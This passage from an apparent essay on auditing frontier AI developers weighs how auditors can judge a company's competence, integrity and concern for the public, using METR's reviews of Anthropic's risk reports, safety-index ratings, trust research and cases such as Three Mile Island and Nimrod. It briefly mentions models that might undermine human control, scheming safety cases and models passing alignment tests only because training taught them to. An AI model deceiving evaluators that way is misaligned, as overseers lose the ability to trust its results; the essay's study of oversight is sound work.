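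Other evidence favours Anthropic. The company gave METR the private version that exposed the difference, and let the private figures appear in METR's review although it could have redacted them. The public report runs to 186 pages, and thezvi credits Anthropic with revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose, provided it is not "silently omitting the worst of it".

A dishonest developer that expects an auditor to read the private report could defeat the comparison by making that report reassuring too and voicing its real doubts only in conversation. A better comparison is with records that staff made for their own use. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 had not reached one of its danger thresholds. It also shared a draft of a critical review by its own stress-testing team.

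Private records can be more alarming than public ones without being more accurate. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Employees can finish their own tasks much faster while the company still has to wait for training runs to end. The gap between "12 times" and Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" therefore doesn't show that Anthropic lied, because the two figures measure different things.

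An auditor also has to read the right version of a risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined another part of the August report for METR using only the internal version. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. Such a review can test the company's private reasoning, but someone else has to check that the public version reflects it.

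Timing is a further limit. The August report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, but the review that revealed the private estimate appeared on 5 November, so the public had only the more confident wording for almost three months.

Anthropic could also decline individual requests for information during METR's assessment, but a legislature can make refusal much harder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. He thinks Congress should get the full METR assessment and whatever else the company knows. Officials could then read the redacted evidence, and if they kept it secret, Anthropic would not have to reveal it to competitors.

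### Promises against conduct

The remaining check is whether the developer kept its published promises. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood and colleagues (2025) examine how an independent party could check this for a company's safety framework. They argue that such reviews can make companies more likely to follow their frameworks and can reassure people inside and outside the company. Reviews also cost money, create security risks and can damage a company's reputation, but they think practices from other industries can partly reduce these problems. The risk to reputation also has a benefit, because a company that fears a bad review has a reason to keep its promises.

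The paper sets out six practical questions and suggests minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive approaches to each. The answers in this table are illustrations of how far apart a weak and a strong review could be:

| Question | A modest answer | A demanding answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who conducts the review? | A firm that the company picks | A firm that an outside body assigns |
| What information can the reviewer use? | Documents that the company supplies | Logs, staff interviews and internal messages as well |
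| How does the reviewer assess compliance? | By checking that each required document exists | By tracing a sample of decisions from the test logs to the final approval |
| What does the public learn? | That a review took place | Every serious breach and what the company did about it |
| How do the findings affect the company's decisions? | Managers consider them | The company fixes serious breaches before its next release |
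| When does the review happen? | Once a year | Before major releases and after serious incidents |

If Heron's testers had skipped most of the attempts promised in the framework, a reviewer working under the modest answers might find only a signed form saying they had followed the procedure. Under the demanding answers, the reviewer would see from the logs that attempts were missing.

Illinois will require something close to a compliance review from 2028. When METR reviewed the August report, it had unusual access to Anthropic but still could not reduce a single rule to a simple pass or fail. METR could say only that the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. But after reading METR's wider assessment and Anthropic's framework, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the framework's "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have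 been crossed already.

Cotra warned in September that people were talking about auditing as if the science were more advanced than it is. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone can verify or falsify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and a model may do well on alignment tests simply because its training taught it to. Cotra thinks that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement, so more of the evidence should be public.

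Her objection is strongest for promises about risk levels and much weaker for promises about procedure. Even without a mature science of AI risk, a reviewer can already find out whether a company ran a test before release, published a report on time or gave an outside assessor the access it had promised. These are modest facts, but they show whether the company does what it says.

A developer that wants to pass a review without behaving well can change its promises, which is easier than falsifying records. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and its August report listed an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes to its framework since the previous report. A reviewer who compares conduct only with the latest version would find no breach in either case. The reviewer should keep every dated version, record what changed and check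 whether the company was close to breaking the old rule at the time. The dates alone will not show whether a company rewrote a rule because it learned the rule was a bad one or because the rule had become too burdensome to keep.

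## Judging the developer's motives and priorities

To judge why a company rewrote a rule, an auditor has to judge, in part, its benevolence towards the people who bear the risk. Benevolence is the hardest of the three qualities to audit. An auditor can test competence by rerunning an experiment, and integrity by comparing a statement with the records behind it, but no record shows how much a company cares about strangers. And whenever safety is also good for business, a selfish company will behave the same way as a caring one.

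Published reviews of safety cases mostly don't assess the developer's benevolence. METR rates the evidence and reasoning in Anthropic's risk reports, and the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case focused on its argument. Both started from the developer's claims, and developers rarely make claims about their own motives in a safety case. It is also hard to prove that a company doesn't care, and an auditor who says so may not be asked to do another review.

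Auditors still need to consider the developer's organisation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* argues in its third counter-case that product tests alone cannot justify deploying an AI system that could cause severe harm. The developer also needs to give evidence about its processes and organisation, as makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices do. The paper identifies four independent ways that a case without such evidence can fail, any one of which would undermine confidence in it.

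The invented Heron case is weak because it depends on nobody outside the company being able to retrain the model for six months. If the sales team asks to offer retraining in month two, an auditor cannot tell from the chemists' questions whether anyone will refuse. The counter-case shows only that DeepMind's safety case gives readers no reason to rely on how the company is run, not that it is badly run.

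### What an auditor can observe instead

A company's rules, budgets and past decisions are evidence of its priorities. Treating them as signs of benevolence is an interpretation, since published audit protocols do not appear to grade benevolence.

An auditor can start by asking who has the power to stop a release. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, rated nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which includes some evidence on this. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which internal body could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. Meta's framework gives its board no power over deployment decisions, and xAI's framework does not specify who makes them.

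Anthropic has an unusual structure in which five trustees with no financial stake in the company can appoint a growing share of its board, and eventually a majority, though a large enough majority of stockholders can change the arrangement. Auditors should ask when anyone last used such a power. If nobody ever has, it may have been unnecessary, or the drawbacks of using it may have been too great.

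Budgets are harder to see. The institute asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Five companies returned the survey, but only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number. It reported "10+" people working on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from bypassing safeguards. This work also protects sales, so it is weaker evidence of benevolence than research into dangers that customers have not raised.

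The institute also counted safety papers published since 2023 and found 46 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI and none from xAI. But a company can publish many safety papers while spending little on safety, or the reverse. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a company allocates its computing power. The auditor should ask what share goes to safety research, as well as the amount. If a company doubles its computing power for safety research while its total quadruples, it can truthfully announce the doubling even though safety's share has halved.

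Pay and ownership can reward speed even among the people whose job is to slow development down. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and oversees its safety practices. After the restructuring in October 2025, the Foundation held shares worth about $130 billion, and it will receive more if OpenAI's valuation reaches a set milestone. A safety delay that cut the valuation by 1% would cost the Foundation about $1.3 billion. The Foundation plans to spend its money on health and on making society more resilient to AI, so its directors could sincerely believe that such a delay would harm the public.

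Employees who own shares face a similar conflict, which a stock market listing can make worse. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to list. By late November, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company. An auditor could ask whether the head of testing gets a bonus for releasing on time, and how much of that person's wealth is in company shares.

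*Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its listing documents that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". This is only weak evidence that the company will accept these consequences, because companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of.

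Better evidence comes from decisions in which safety and revenue conflicted. In early 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It lost the contract, although the refusal may also have pleased staff and other customers. However, the institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic's remaining military work. A company that refuses some uses may still know little about the harm caused by the rest. When an interviewer asked about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system.

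Staff can also say how such conflicts usually end. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned in September and said that both companies cared more about beating competitors than about safety. Some of Anthropic's safety researchers publicly supported him, according to the same article. Joe Benton called his account "broadly accurate", and Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team, said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. This is serious testimony about Anthropic's priorities, but it also suggests that employees feel free to criticise the company.

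Single episodes can mislead, because the company will remember the ones that flatter it. An auditor should ask for every case in which safety staff requested a delay or restriction, including the time and revenue at stake and the outcome. Suppose Heron's managers agreed to 9 of 12 such requests, but each of the nine set the company back less than a week, and each of the three they refused would have cost a quarter's revenue. The approval rate alone would overstate how much they prioritize safety.

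### How outside raters attempt it

For the AI Safety Index, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, from public documents, news reports and its survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

The indicator closest to motive is "Company Structure & Mandate", which measures whether a company has enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit. It belongs to the governance area, along with three indicators on whistleblowing.

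| Company | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 paper by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The governance criteria are the closest to motive. They cover whether a senior executive is responsible for risk, whether internal auditors check the work, and who has the final decision or a veto. The median score for having a risk executive was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored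 0% on internal audit.

These governance scores reveal more about a developer's priorities than most of the others do. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every governance criterion would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%. For risk analysis, the figures are 39% and 17%. Nobody yet knows how to estimate some AI risks well, so a low score for risk analysis may reflect immature science. But any large company can appoint a risk officer, so a failure to do so is more likely to reflect its priorities than its abilities.

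Both ratings depend mostly on what companies choose to publish. The institute says it has to assume official reports are true and struggles to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. Its reviewers disagreed about companies with almost no public record of whistleblowing, since silence could mean that employees had no complaints or were afraid to make them. SaferAI's researchers scored whether a commitment was in the document, so a company could score well without keeping its commitments.

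Meta is an example of how far a developer's conduct can differ from its policy. The institute gave Meta's whistleblowing policy 4.7 out of 10, not far behind the top score of 5.7, which went to Anthropic. But Meta also obtained an arbitration ruling that stops a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir about the company, with a fine of $50,000 per breach.

The raters' own views also affect the results. Two of the institute's 37 indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could care about the public and still reject that call. Mistral, which came last, told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the method penalises developers who release their models' weights and let customers add their own controls.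 The objection has some merit for safeguards, but a company that releases weights can still publish a whistleblowing policy.

The two ratings are also not independent, because SaferAI supplied the institute with its indicators and evidence on safety frameworks. Anthropic's first place in both is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks.

### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to halt development of its models if they outpaced its safety procedures, according to *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026). The company said the industry had not reached the consensus on risk that it had hoped for. It argued that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could become less safe. One of the institute's reviewers said Anthropic now commits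 only to considering a pause, depending on what competitors do.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. On 18 November, shortly before the company's listing, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and a broad group of public figures issued *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI that the company warns about, and of using its safety image to attract investors while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

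The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls its signatories a rare coalition. They include Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. People with such different views may agree that Anthropic's image is misleading without agreeing that it should have kept the promise. The statement does not specify the pledges. If it means the February decision, "quietly" does not fit well, because Anthropic announced and explained it in a blog post.

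The decision can be read in three ways, each of which puts a different quality in doubt:

| Reading | Quality in doubt | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A broken promise | Integrity | Internal forecasts showed that the old rule would soon require a pause, or the company kept using the promise to reassure people after deciding to drop it |
| A change of priorities | Benevolence | Board papers discussed revenue and investors at length but hardly mentioned the added danger to the public |
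| An honest revision | Competence, for making a promise it could not sensibly keep | Staff compared a lone pause with other options before the decision, and the company accepted other costly safeguards in its place |

A promise to pause is valuable only if the developer keeps it when it has strong reasons not to pause. Dropping the promise before then avoids a breach, but leaves the people who relied on it no better off than if the developer had broken it. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 had just exceeded Anthropic's limit on an automated test of AI research, so the old rule may have been closer to applying than before, though this does not show that it would have required a pause.

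An auditor should also check whether Anthropic still benefits from the old promise. In September, Anthropic defended its record by pointing to its scaling policy, which City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* describes as setting out when to slow development. Readers could easily infer a firmer commitment than the one now in force.

Anthropic filed confidentially for its listing about four months after it weakened its pause commitment, which is consistent with a shift in priorities. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened theirs. If most companies under the same pressure would do this, the decision is better evidence of that pressure than of Anthropic's particular motives.

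The stated reason deserves to be taken seriously, because the public could be worse off if a careful developer stops and a careless one takes the lead. However, every developer can think of itself as the careful one, and if each waits for the others, nobody pauses. Anthropic could also have foreseen that competitors might not follow, so even an honest revision would count against its earlier judgement.

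Anthropic's substitutes for the promise are mixed evidence. By June, its framework provided for outside reviews of its risk reports and of its compliance with its own procedures. These reviews place a real burden on the company. That month it also proposed a global system for suspending frontier development, on condition that no competitor took advantage. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reports that most observers thought this condition nearly impossible to meet soon, so the proposal committed Anthropic to very little.

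Public evidence shows that Anthropic weakened an important promise, but it does not establish why. The researchers who drafted the change and the executives who approved it could have had different reasons. Dated drafts, board minutes and written objections from safety staff would help to distinguish those reasons.

### Should auditors ignore motive?

Auditors have good reason to examine a developer's incentives rather than its leaders' motives. They can read a bonus scheme, but they cannot directly observe what leaders intend. Even well-meaning leaders can be replaced, or may act as anyone else would under enough pressure. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, on an Effective Altruism forum site, summarises a critique arguing that fundraising and competition drive Anthropic's decisions more than formal safety rules do. If that is right, the sincerity of its founders matters little. Regulators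 can also change incentives more easily than motives, for example by requiring an independent veto over releases.

Companies with similar incentives can behave differently. Suppose two developers both lose money when they report a danger, but one has reported nine of its last ten costly findings and the other only two. An auditor who looked only at incentives would expect the same from both next time. The difference matters most for dangers the auditor cannot see, because the public depends on the company to report them. An auditor in Illinois will have to consider motive to some extent anyway, because the state's ban on misleading statements exempts those made in good faith.

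This reply justifies examining conduct closely, but it doesn't require auditors to judge what anyone feels. They can use incentives to decide where to look hardest, then report what the company did when safety was expensive. For example, an auditor might report that managers refused all three requests that would have cost a quarter's revenue, a finding the company can check and dispute. The auditor should not add that the managers don't care about the public, which is a guess about their motives, unless the company's own records support it.

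## Whether the three qualities can be told apart: experiments and older industries

An auditor who reports separately on competence, benevolence and integrity assumes that a developer can do well on one and badly on another, and that the evidence will show it. But people may judge all three qualities from a single impression of the company. If an auditor interprets a developer's omissions generously because they admire its engineering, the three findings all reflect the same opinion.

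### Ratings that rise and fall together

The largest body of evidence comes from workplaces. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* (Colquitt, Scott and LePine, 2007) combined 132 samples from 119 articles, mostly on how much people trusted their leaders or co-workers. In one widely used questionnaire, employees say whether the other person is well qualified (competence), looks out for what matters to them (benevolence) and keeps their word (integrity).

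The ratings overlapped heavily. After a correction for measurement error, the correlation was 0.62 between competence and benevolence, 0.66 between competence and integrity, and 0.68 between benevolence and integrity. If ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.68 means that about 74% of the people in the top half for integrity are also in the top half for benevolence, compared with 50% if the two ratings were unrelated.

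Each quality still had some effect of its own on trust:

| Quality | Correlation with trust | Separate effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Benevolence | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Integrity | 0.62 | 0.15 |

The last column shows how many standard deviations trust rises when one quality rises by one standard deviation and the other two stay the same. Integrity's value is small because the other two qualities also predict much of what it predicts. Its plain correlation with trust is almost as high as benevolence's.

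This overlap makes estimates of each quality's separate effect unreliable. In the same analysis, people who rated someone's integrity highly tended to do their own jobs better, but they seemed to do them slightly worse once the model held the other ratings constant. Colquitt and colleagues suspected that the overlap caused this reversal. They had thousands of ratings, whereas the two sets of outside ratings of AI developers cover nine and twelve companies. No statistical method could separate the qualities with so few companies, so auditors have to do it by collecting different evidence for each quality.

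The correlations do not show why the ratings agree. Raters may let a good impression of one quality influence their ratings of the others, or well-run organisations may be both more skilled and more honest. Colquitt and colleagues warn that the figures could be too high where the same person supplied all the ratings. An audit team can reduce this problem by giving the test logs to one member and the record of promises to another, and having each write up their findings before they talk. If the two still agree, it is less likely that an impression of one quality influenced the rating of the other.

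The workplace figures are also a poor basis for weighting the qualities in a score. Integrity correlated with trust at 0.67 when people rated a leader but at only 0.13 when they rated a co-worker, perhaps because fairness and promises matter more when the other party has power over you. In a separate meta-analysis of trust between organisations, Connelly et al. (2015) concluded that competence helps partners work together efficiently but a reputation for integrity helps even more. A frontier developer is an organisation with considerable power over the public, so both results suggest that integrity deserves more weight than the 0.15 implies. But both describe what makes people trust, which may differ from what makes a developer safe to rely on.

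### Two grades for robots

Research on robots has tested whether people separate performance from moral qualities. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes how a questionnaire for this was developed. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), Malle and Ullman cut the initial 62 items to 16. Half of these concern performance, such as "capable" and "consistent", and half morality, such as "candid" and "principled".

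The same two researchers used the questionnaire in *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (2019), an experiment with 798 people in 32 groups. A robot's behaviour became better or worse in one of four respects: reliability, capability, ethics or sincerity. People noticed all four kinds of change, but their ratings fitted two dimensions better than four, with reliability and capability forming one and ethics and sincerity the other.

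This suggests that people can tell competence from moral character but struggle to distinguish the qualities within it. A later version of the questionnaire includes benevolence and groups it with ethics and transparency on the moral side. The workplace data support this only weakly, because the correlation between benevolence and integrity was the highest of the three but similar to the others. Auditors can therefore reasonably expect to separate competence from character, but they will have to work harder to separate concern for the public from honesty. The experiment also made the task easier than it would be in an audit, because the researchers changed one quality at a time.

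### Why one lie counts for more than one mistake

People also draw different conclusions from a single failure, depending on whether it looks like a lapse of skill or of honesty. The standard explanation comes from the psychologists Reeder and Brewer (1979). A skilled person can perform well or badly, depending on effort and circumstances, but an unskilled person cannot perform well, so one success is strong evidence of skill and one failure is only weak evidence against it. Dishonest people, by contrast, often behave honestly because it benefits them or because somebody is watching, but people assume that an honest person will not cheat. They therefore infer little from one honest act but treat one dishonest act as strong evidence of dishonesty. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) gives the examples of a player seen as a home run hitter after a single home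 run and a person seen as an embezzler after a single theft.

*Evolutionary Influences on Attribution and Affect* lists ten publications that support this theory, though Reeder was the first author of half of them. The theory is about what people assume, but an auditor can apply it to evidence by asking how much more often a bad developer would act in a given way than a good one. The percentages below are invented, and in each row the auditor starts out thinking the developer is equally likely to have or lack the quality.

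| Finding | Developers with the quality that would do this | Developers without it that would do this | What the auditor should now think |
|---|---|---|---|
| It knowingly reported a false test result | 1% of honest ones | 20% of dishonest ones | 95% likely to be dishonest |
| It worded a summary too reassuringly | 40% of honest ones | 80% of dishonest ones | 67% likely to be dishonest |
| It ran a badly designed test | 50% of competent ones | 80% of incompetent ones | 62% likely to be incompetent |
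| It found a subtle danger that everyone else had missed | 40% of competent ones | 4% of incompetent ones | 91% likely to be competent |

The second row matters because much of what auditors find is mild. In *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly*, Rusconi, Sacchi and colleagues (2017) argue that earlier research concentrated on extreme behaviour. They asked 48 Italian students how likely an honest person was to act dishonestly, how likely a dishonest person was to act honestly, and the same for 14 other moral traits. On average, the students thought good people were 5.6 percentage points more likely than bad people to act out of character. Three further studies found the same pattern for ordinary lapses.

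So people do not expect honest people to be perfect, and an auditor should not treat every slanted sentence as proof of bad character. The statement in Anthropic's August report that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2" belongs in the second row at worst, whereas a fabricated test result would belong in the first.

### Calling a false statement an error

If one lie is so damaging, a developer caught in a false statement has a strong reason to call it a mistake. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues measured how much difference that label makes. They showed 200 students a video of a job interview with an accountant whose previous employer had accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's gains. Some students heard that she had not known the tax rules, and others heard that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised and promised it would not happen again,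 or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

In a second experiment, 444 other students saw the same interviews and then read an official ruling on whether she was guilty. The table gives the average ratings of her integrity on a seven-point scale:

| Accusation | Her response | Rating with no ruling | Rating after a guilty ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| She did not know the rules | Apology | 5.32 | 4.60 |
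| She did not know the rules | Denial | 4.27 | 2.62 |
| She did it on purpose | Apology | 2.73 | 2.63 |
| She did it on purpose | Denial | 4.39 | 2.72 |

The error in the tax return was the same every time. When she apologised, students rated her integrity 2.6 points higher if they thought she had made the error out of ignorance than if they thought it was deliberate. When the error was deliberate and the ruling had shown that she was guilty, students rated her integrity no lower if she had denied it than if she had confessed, although they were less willing to hire her.

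A smaller pilot study with 71 students bears directly on whether people can tell the qualities apart. The students rated the accountant just before and just after the accusation, without hearing her reply. The accusation of ignorance lowered their ratings of her competence by 3.0 points and her integrity by 1.8, while the accusation of deliberate misconduct lowered integrity by 3.0 points and competence by 1.9. In both cases, the rating for the unquestioned quality fell about three-fifths as much as the rating for the questioned one. Kim and colleagues suggest that the students may have expected more bad news because the video stopped at the accusation.

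The spillover did not always occur, however. In the first main experiment, where students also heard her reply, ratings of competence and integrity had a correlation of only 0.09. This was partly due to the design, in which each accusation lowered a different rating. But the result does show that people can separate the two qualities when they have specific information about what went wrong.

An auditor who relied on impressions would reward a developer for describing every false statement as an honest error. The reward may be smaller than in the experiment, where the accuser supplied the explanation, because a developer that picks its own may meet more suspicion. The students were also judging a stranger from a short video, whereas an auditor can ask for drafts and messages and take weeks to read them.

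The auditor can test the explanation against those records. If a false statement was an honest error, the developer should be able to show where the wrong figure came from, and nobody who approved the statement should have had the right one. In the Heron example, if the executive who signed the safety case had only the manager's summary, the signature was an honest mistake. If the tester's original note about the 4 dangerous answers was in the executive's inbox, the auditor needs to know whether the executive had opened it. The developer's response to the error is also evidence, so Anthropic's decision to investigate and correct its answer about training pressure counts in its favour.

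### Experienced auditors listening for lies

Hobson, Mayew and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Experienced Auditors’ Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives*, tested whether 31 financial auditors, with an average of 24 years' experience, could detect deception by chief executives. Each auditor read, and in some cases also heard, extracts from four calls in which chief executives answered questions from financial analysts. The extracts came from ten companies in total. Five had later restated their results in circumstances that pointed to fraud, and the auditors had to identify those companies.

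The researchers told half the auditors that people often feel uncomfortable when they lie, and that signs of this discomfort can reveal deception.

| | Correct about fraudulent companies | Correct about other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors without the hint | 43% | 83% |
| Auditors with the hint | 70% | 72% |

Without the hint, the auditors missed more than half of the frauds. Hobson and colleagues think auditors learn over their careers to avoid false accusations. An auditor who raises a suspicion has to do extra work, may upset the client, can get a worse performance review, and gets little reward for being right. Auditors of AI developers are in a similar position, because they depend on the companies for access.

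The hint helped mainly by making a finding of no fraud more informative. Suppose a company initially has an even chance of being fraudulent. A finding of no fraud lowers that chance only to 41% if the auditor didn't have the hint, but to 29% if the auditor did. An accusation raises it to about 71% or 72% in either case. None of these figures is high or low enough to settle whether a company has integrity.

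The experiment probably also overstates how well the method works. For eight of the ten companies, the researchers had deliberately chosen calls in which the fraudulent companies' executives showed much more vocal discomfort than the others. A safety case gives an auditor even fewer cues, because it is a written document with many authors. And if bad news never reached the executive who signs the case, the executive believes it and has no reason to feel uncomfortable. Interviews are still useful for learning facts that the auditor can check, but an auditor should put little weight on whether someone seemed sincere.

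### Three Mile Island and the character of a company

Regulators of dangerous industries have had to make formal decisions about competence and honesty. In March 1979, part of the reactor core melted in Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Unit 1 was undamaged and already shut for refuelling. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the owners to keep it shut while a licensing board held public hearings, partly on whether the company's management was competent to run it.

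In August 1981, the board found in the company's favour on management, but it left part of the question open because it had learned that operators at Unit 1 had cheated in the NRC's licensing examinations that April. The cheating raised doubts about the operators' honesty. It also removed some of the evidence of their competence, since the examinations were supposed to show what they knew. The board reopened the hearings and appointed a special master to take evidence. In July 1982 it again found in the company's favour, with conditions, although it disagreed with some of the harsher conclusions about the managers that the special master had drawn from the same testimony.

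Before the accident, operators at Unit 2 had to test regularly how fast water was leaking from the reactor's cooling system. When a result exceeded the limit, they often discarded it and reran the test, and some manipulated the test to get an acceptable figure. In 1984 the company that had run the plant, Metropolitan Edison, pleaded guilty to one criminal charge over these tests and did not contest six others.

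This is a real example of running several tests and reporting the best result. It also shows how weak competence can lead to dishonesty. Many operators considered the leak test unreliable, so discarding a bad result may have seemed harmless to them. Competent managers would have fixed the test or found out why it kept failing. Staff at an AI developer who think a required safety test is meaningless face the same temptation, so auditors should ask testers which tests they don't trust.

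The NRC's commissioners voted four to one in May 1985 to let Unit 1 restart. They treated integrity as a separate question from technical skill, and required reasonable assurance that the company had enough character to run the plant safely and follow the rules. They considered past misconduct if it had a rational connection to safe operation, but also what had changed since. By then a new company, GPU Nuclear, was running the plant, and many of the senior people had left.

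The decision took almost six years, and the NRC had sworn testimony, examination papers and the results of a criminal case. An auditor with three weeks in a developer's office cannot match that. The NRC could also take its time because the reactor stayed shut, whereas an AI model usually stays in use while auditors investigate. An auditor can more easily copy the way the commissioners framed the question, by asking whether misconduct bears on the safety claim, who was responsible, and whether those people still control the tests.

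### The fit and proper test

British financial regulation routinely separates the qualities. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) must be satisfied that people in senior posts at banks and other financial firms are "fit and proper". It looks mainly at three things: honesty, integrity and reputation; competence and capability; and financial soundness. Someone can fail on any one of them. Firms must also reassess many of their own staff every year.

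Benevolence is not on the list. The FCA covers concern for customers in its conduct rules, one of which requires staff to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. This supports the idea that auditors should judge what a company does for the people at risk rather than how it feels about them.

The FCA's cases also show that a false statement can fall between an honest error and a lie. In 2019 Barclays sent the FCA a letter about the relationship between its chief executive, Jes Staley, and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The FCA later decided that the letter misled it about how close the two had been and when they had last been in contact. Staley had not written the letter, but he had approved it. The FCA found that he had done so recklessly and banned him from senior posts in the industry for lack of integrity. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025.

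Recklessness is a useful concept for auditors because the person who signs a safety case is rarely the person who ran the tests. Suppose Heron's executive had heard that something went wrong in testing, didn't ask what, and signed anyway. That would be worse than a mistake, though not quite a lie. An auditor can investigate recklessness by asking who approved each important statement, what they had been told, and what they checked.

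Even an experienced regulator can misclassify a failure. In 2023 the same tribunal rejected the FCA's finding that three former employees of the private bank Julius Baer had acted without integrity, although it criticised some of their conduct. The FCA had years to investigate and legal powers to demand documents. An AI auditor that has neither should be slower to allege bad faith, and should describe the conduct precisely enough that readers can judge it even if they reject the label.

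The test also transfers imperfectly because it works best on named individuals, and many people share responsibility for a frontier developer's safety case. A developer could make the auditor's job easier by naming one person who answers for each main claim.

### Incompetence, complacency and cynicism in one safety case

The review of the Nimrod crash is the closest precedent, because it examined a safety case and the organisations behind it. Fourteen people died when the aircraft caught fire in 2006. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the safety case for the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser. In his 2009 report, Charles Haddon-Cave called the production of the safety case "a story of incompetence, complacency, and cynicism".

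Haddon-Cave found all three in the same piece of work. The safety case contained many errors and missed the most important dangers, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. People at all three organisations assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for over 30 years, so the work became a box-ticking exercise. When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave concluded that the company gave its customer the misleading impression that the job was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.

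Incompetence and cynicism correspond fairly well to failures of competence and integrity, though this matching is an interpretation. Complacency is harder to place. It could be too little concern for the crews, or poor reasoning, since 30 years of flying did not show that each hazard was under control. People who believed that the aircraft was safe also saw little reason to do the analysis properly, and BAE Systems then had unfinished analysis to hide. Because the failings contributed to one another in this way, an auditor who insisted on a single cause would have misdescribed what happened.

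Staff at an AI developer could likewise assume that a new model is safe because the last five caused no disaster, rush the tests, and then play down the gaps when the release date arrives. But Nimrod is one case, and people studied it because it ended in a crash. It shows that the three failings can occur together, but not how often they do. Haddon-Cave also knew which hazard had proved fatal, and he had almost two years to question the people involved.

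QinetiQ had neither advantage, but it did not need them to refuse its endorsement. According to the review, it supported the safety case without having read BAE Systems' reports. If it had read them and counted the unresolved hazards, it could have refused to endorse the work without first deciding whether the people who produced it were incompetent, complacent or cynical.

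## Reaching and wording the verdict

QinetiQ could have justified refusing its endorsement by counting unresolved hazards. Many auditors will instead face a developer whose tests found no danger and whose documents are consistent, and will have only some doubts about how well its staff test and how freely they report. They must then decide how much those doubts reduce the value of a clean report, meaning one in which the developer looked for a danger and reported none.

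### What a clean report is worth

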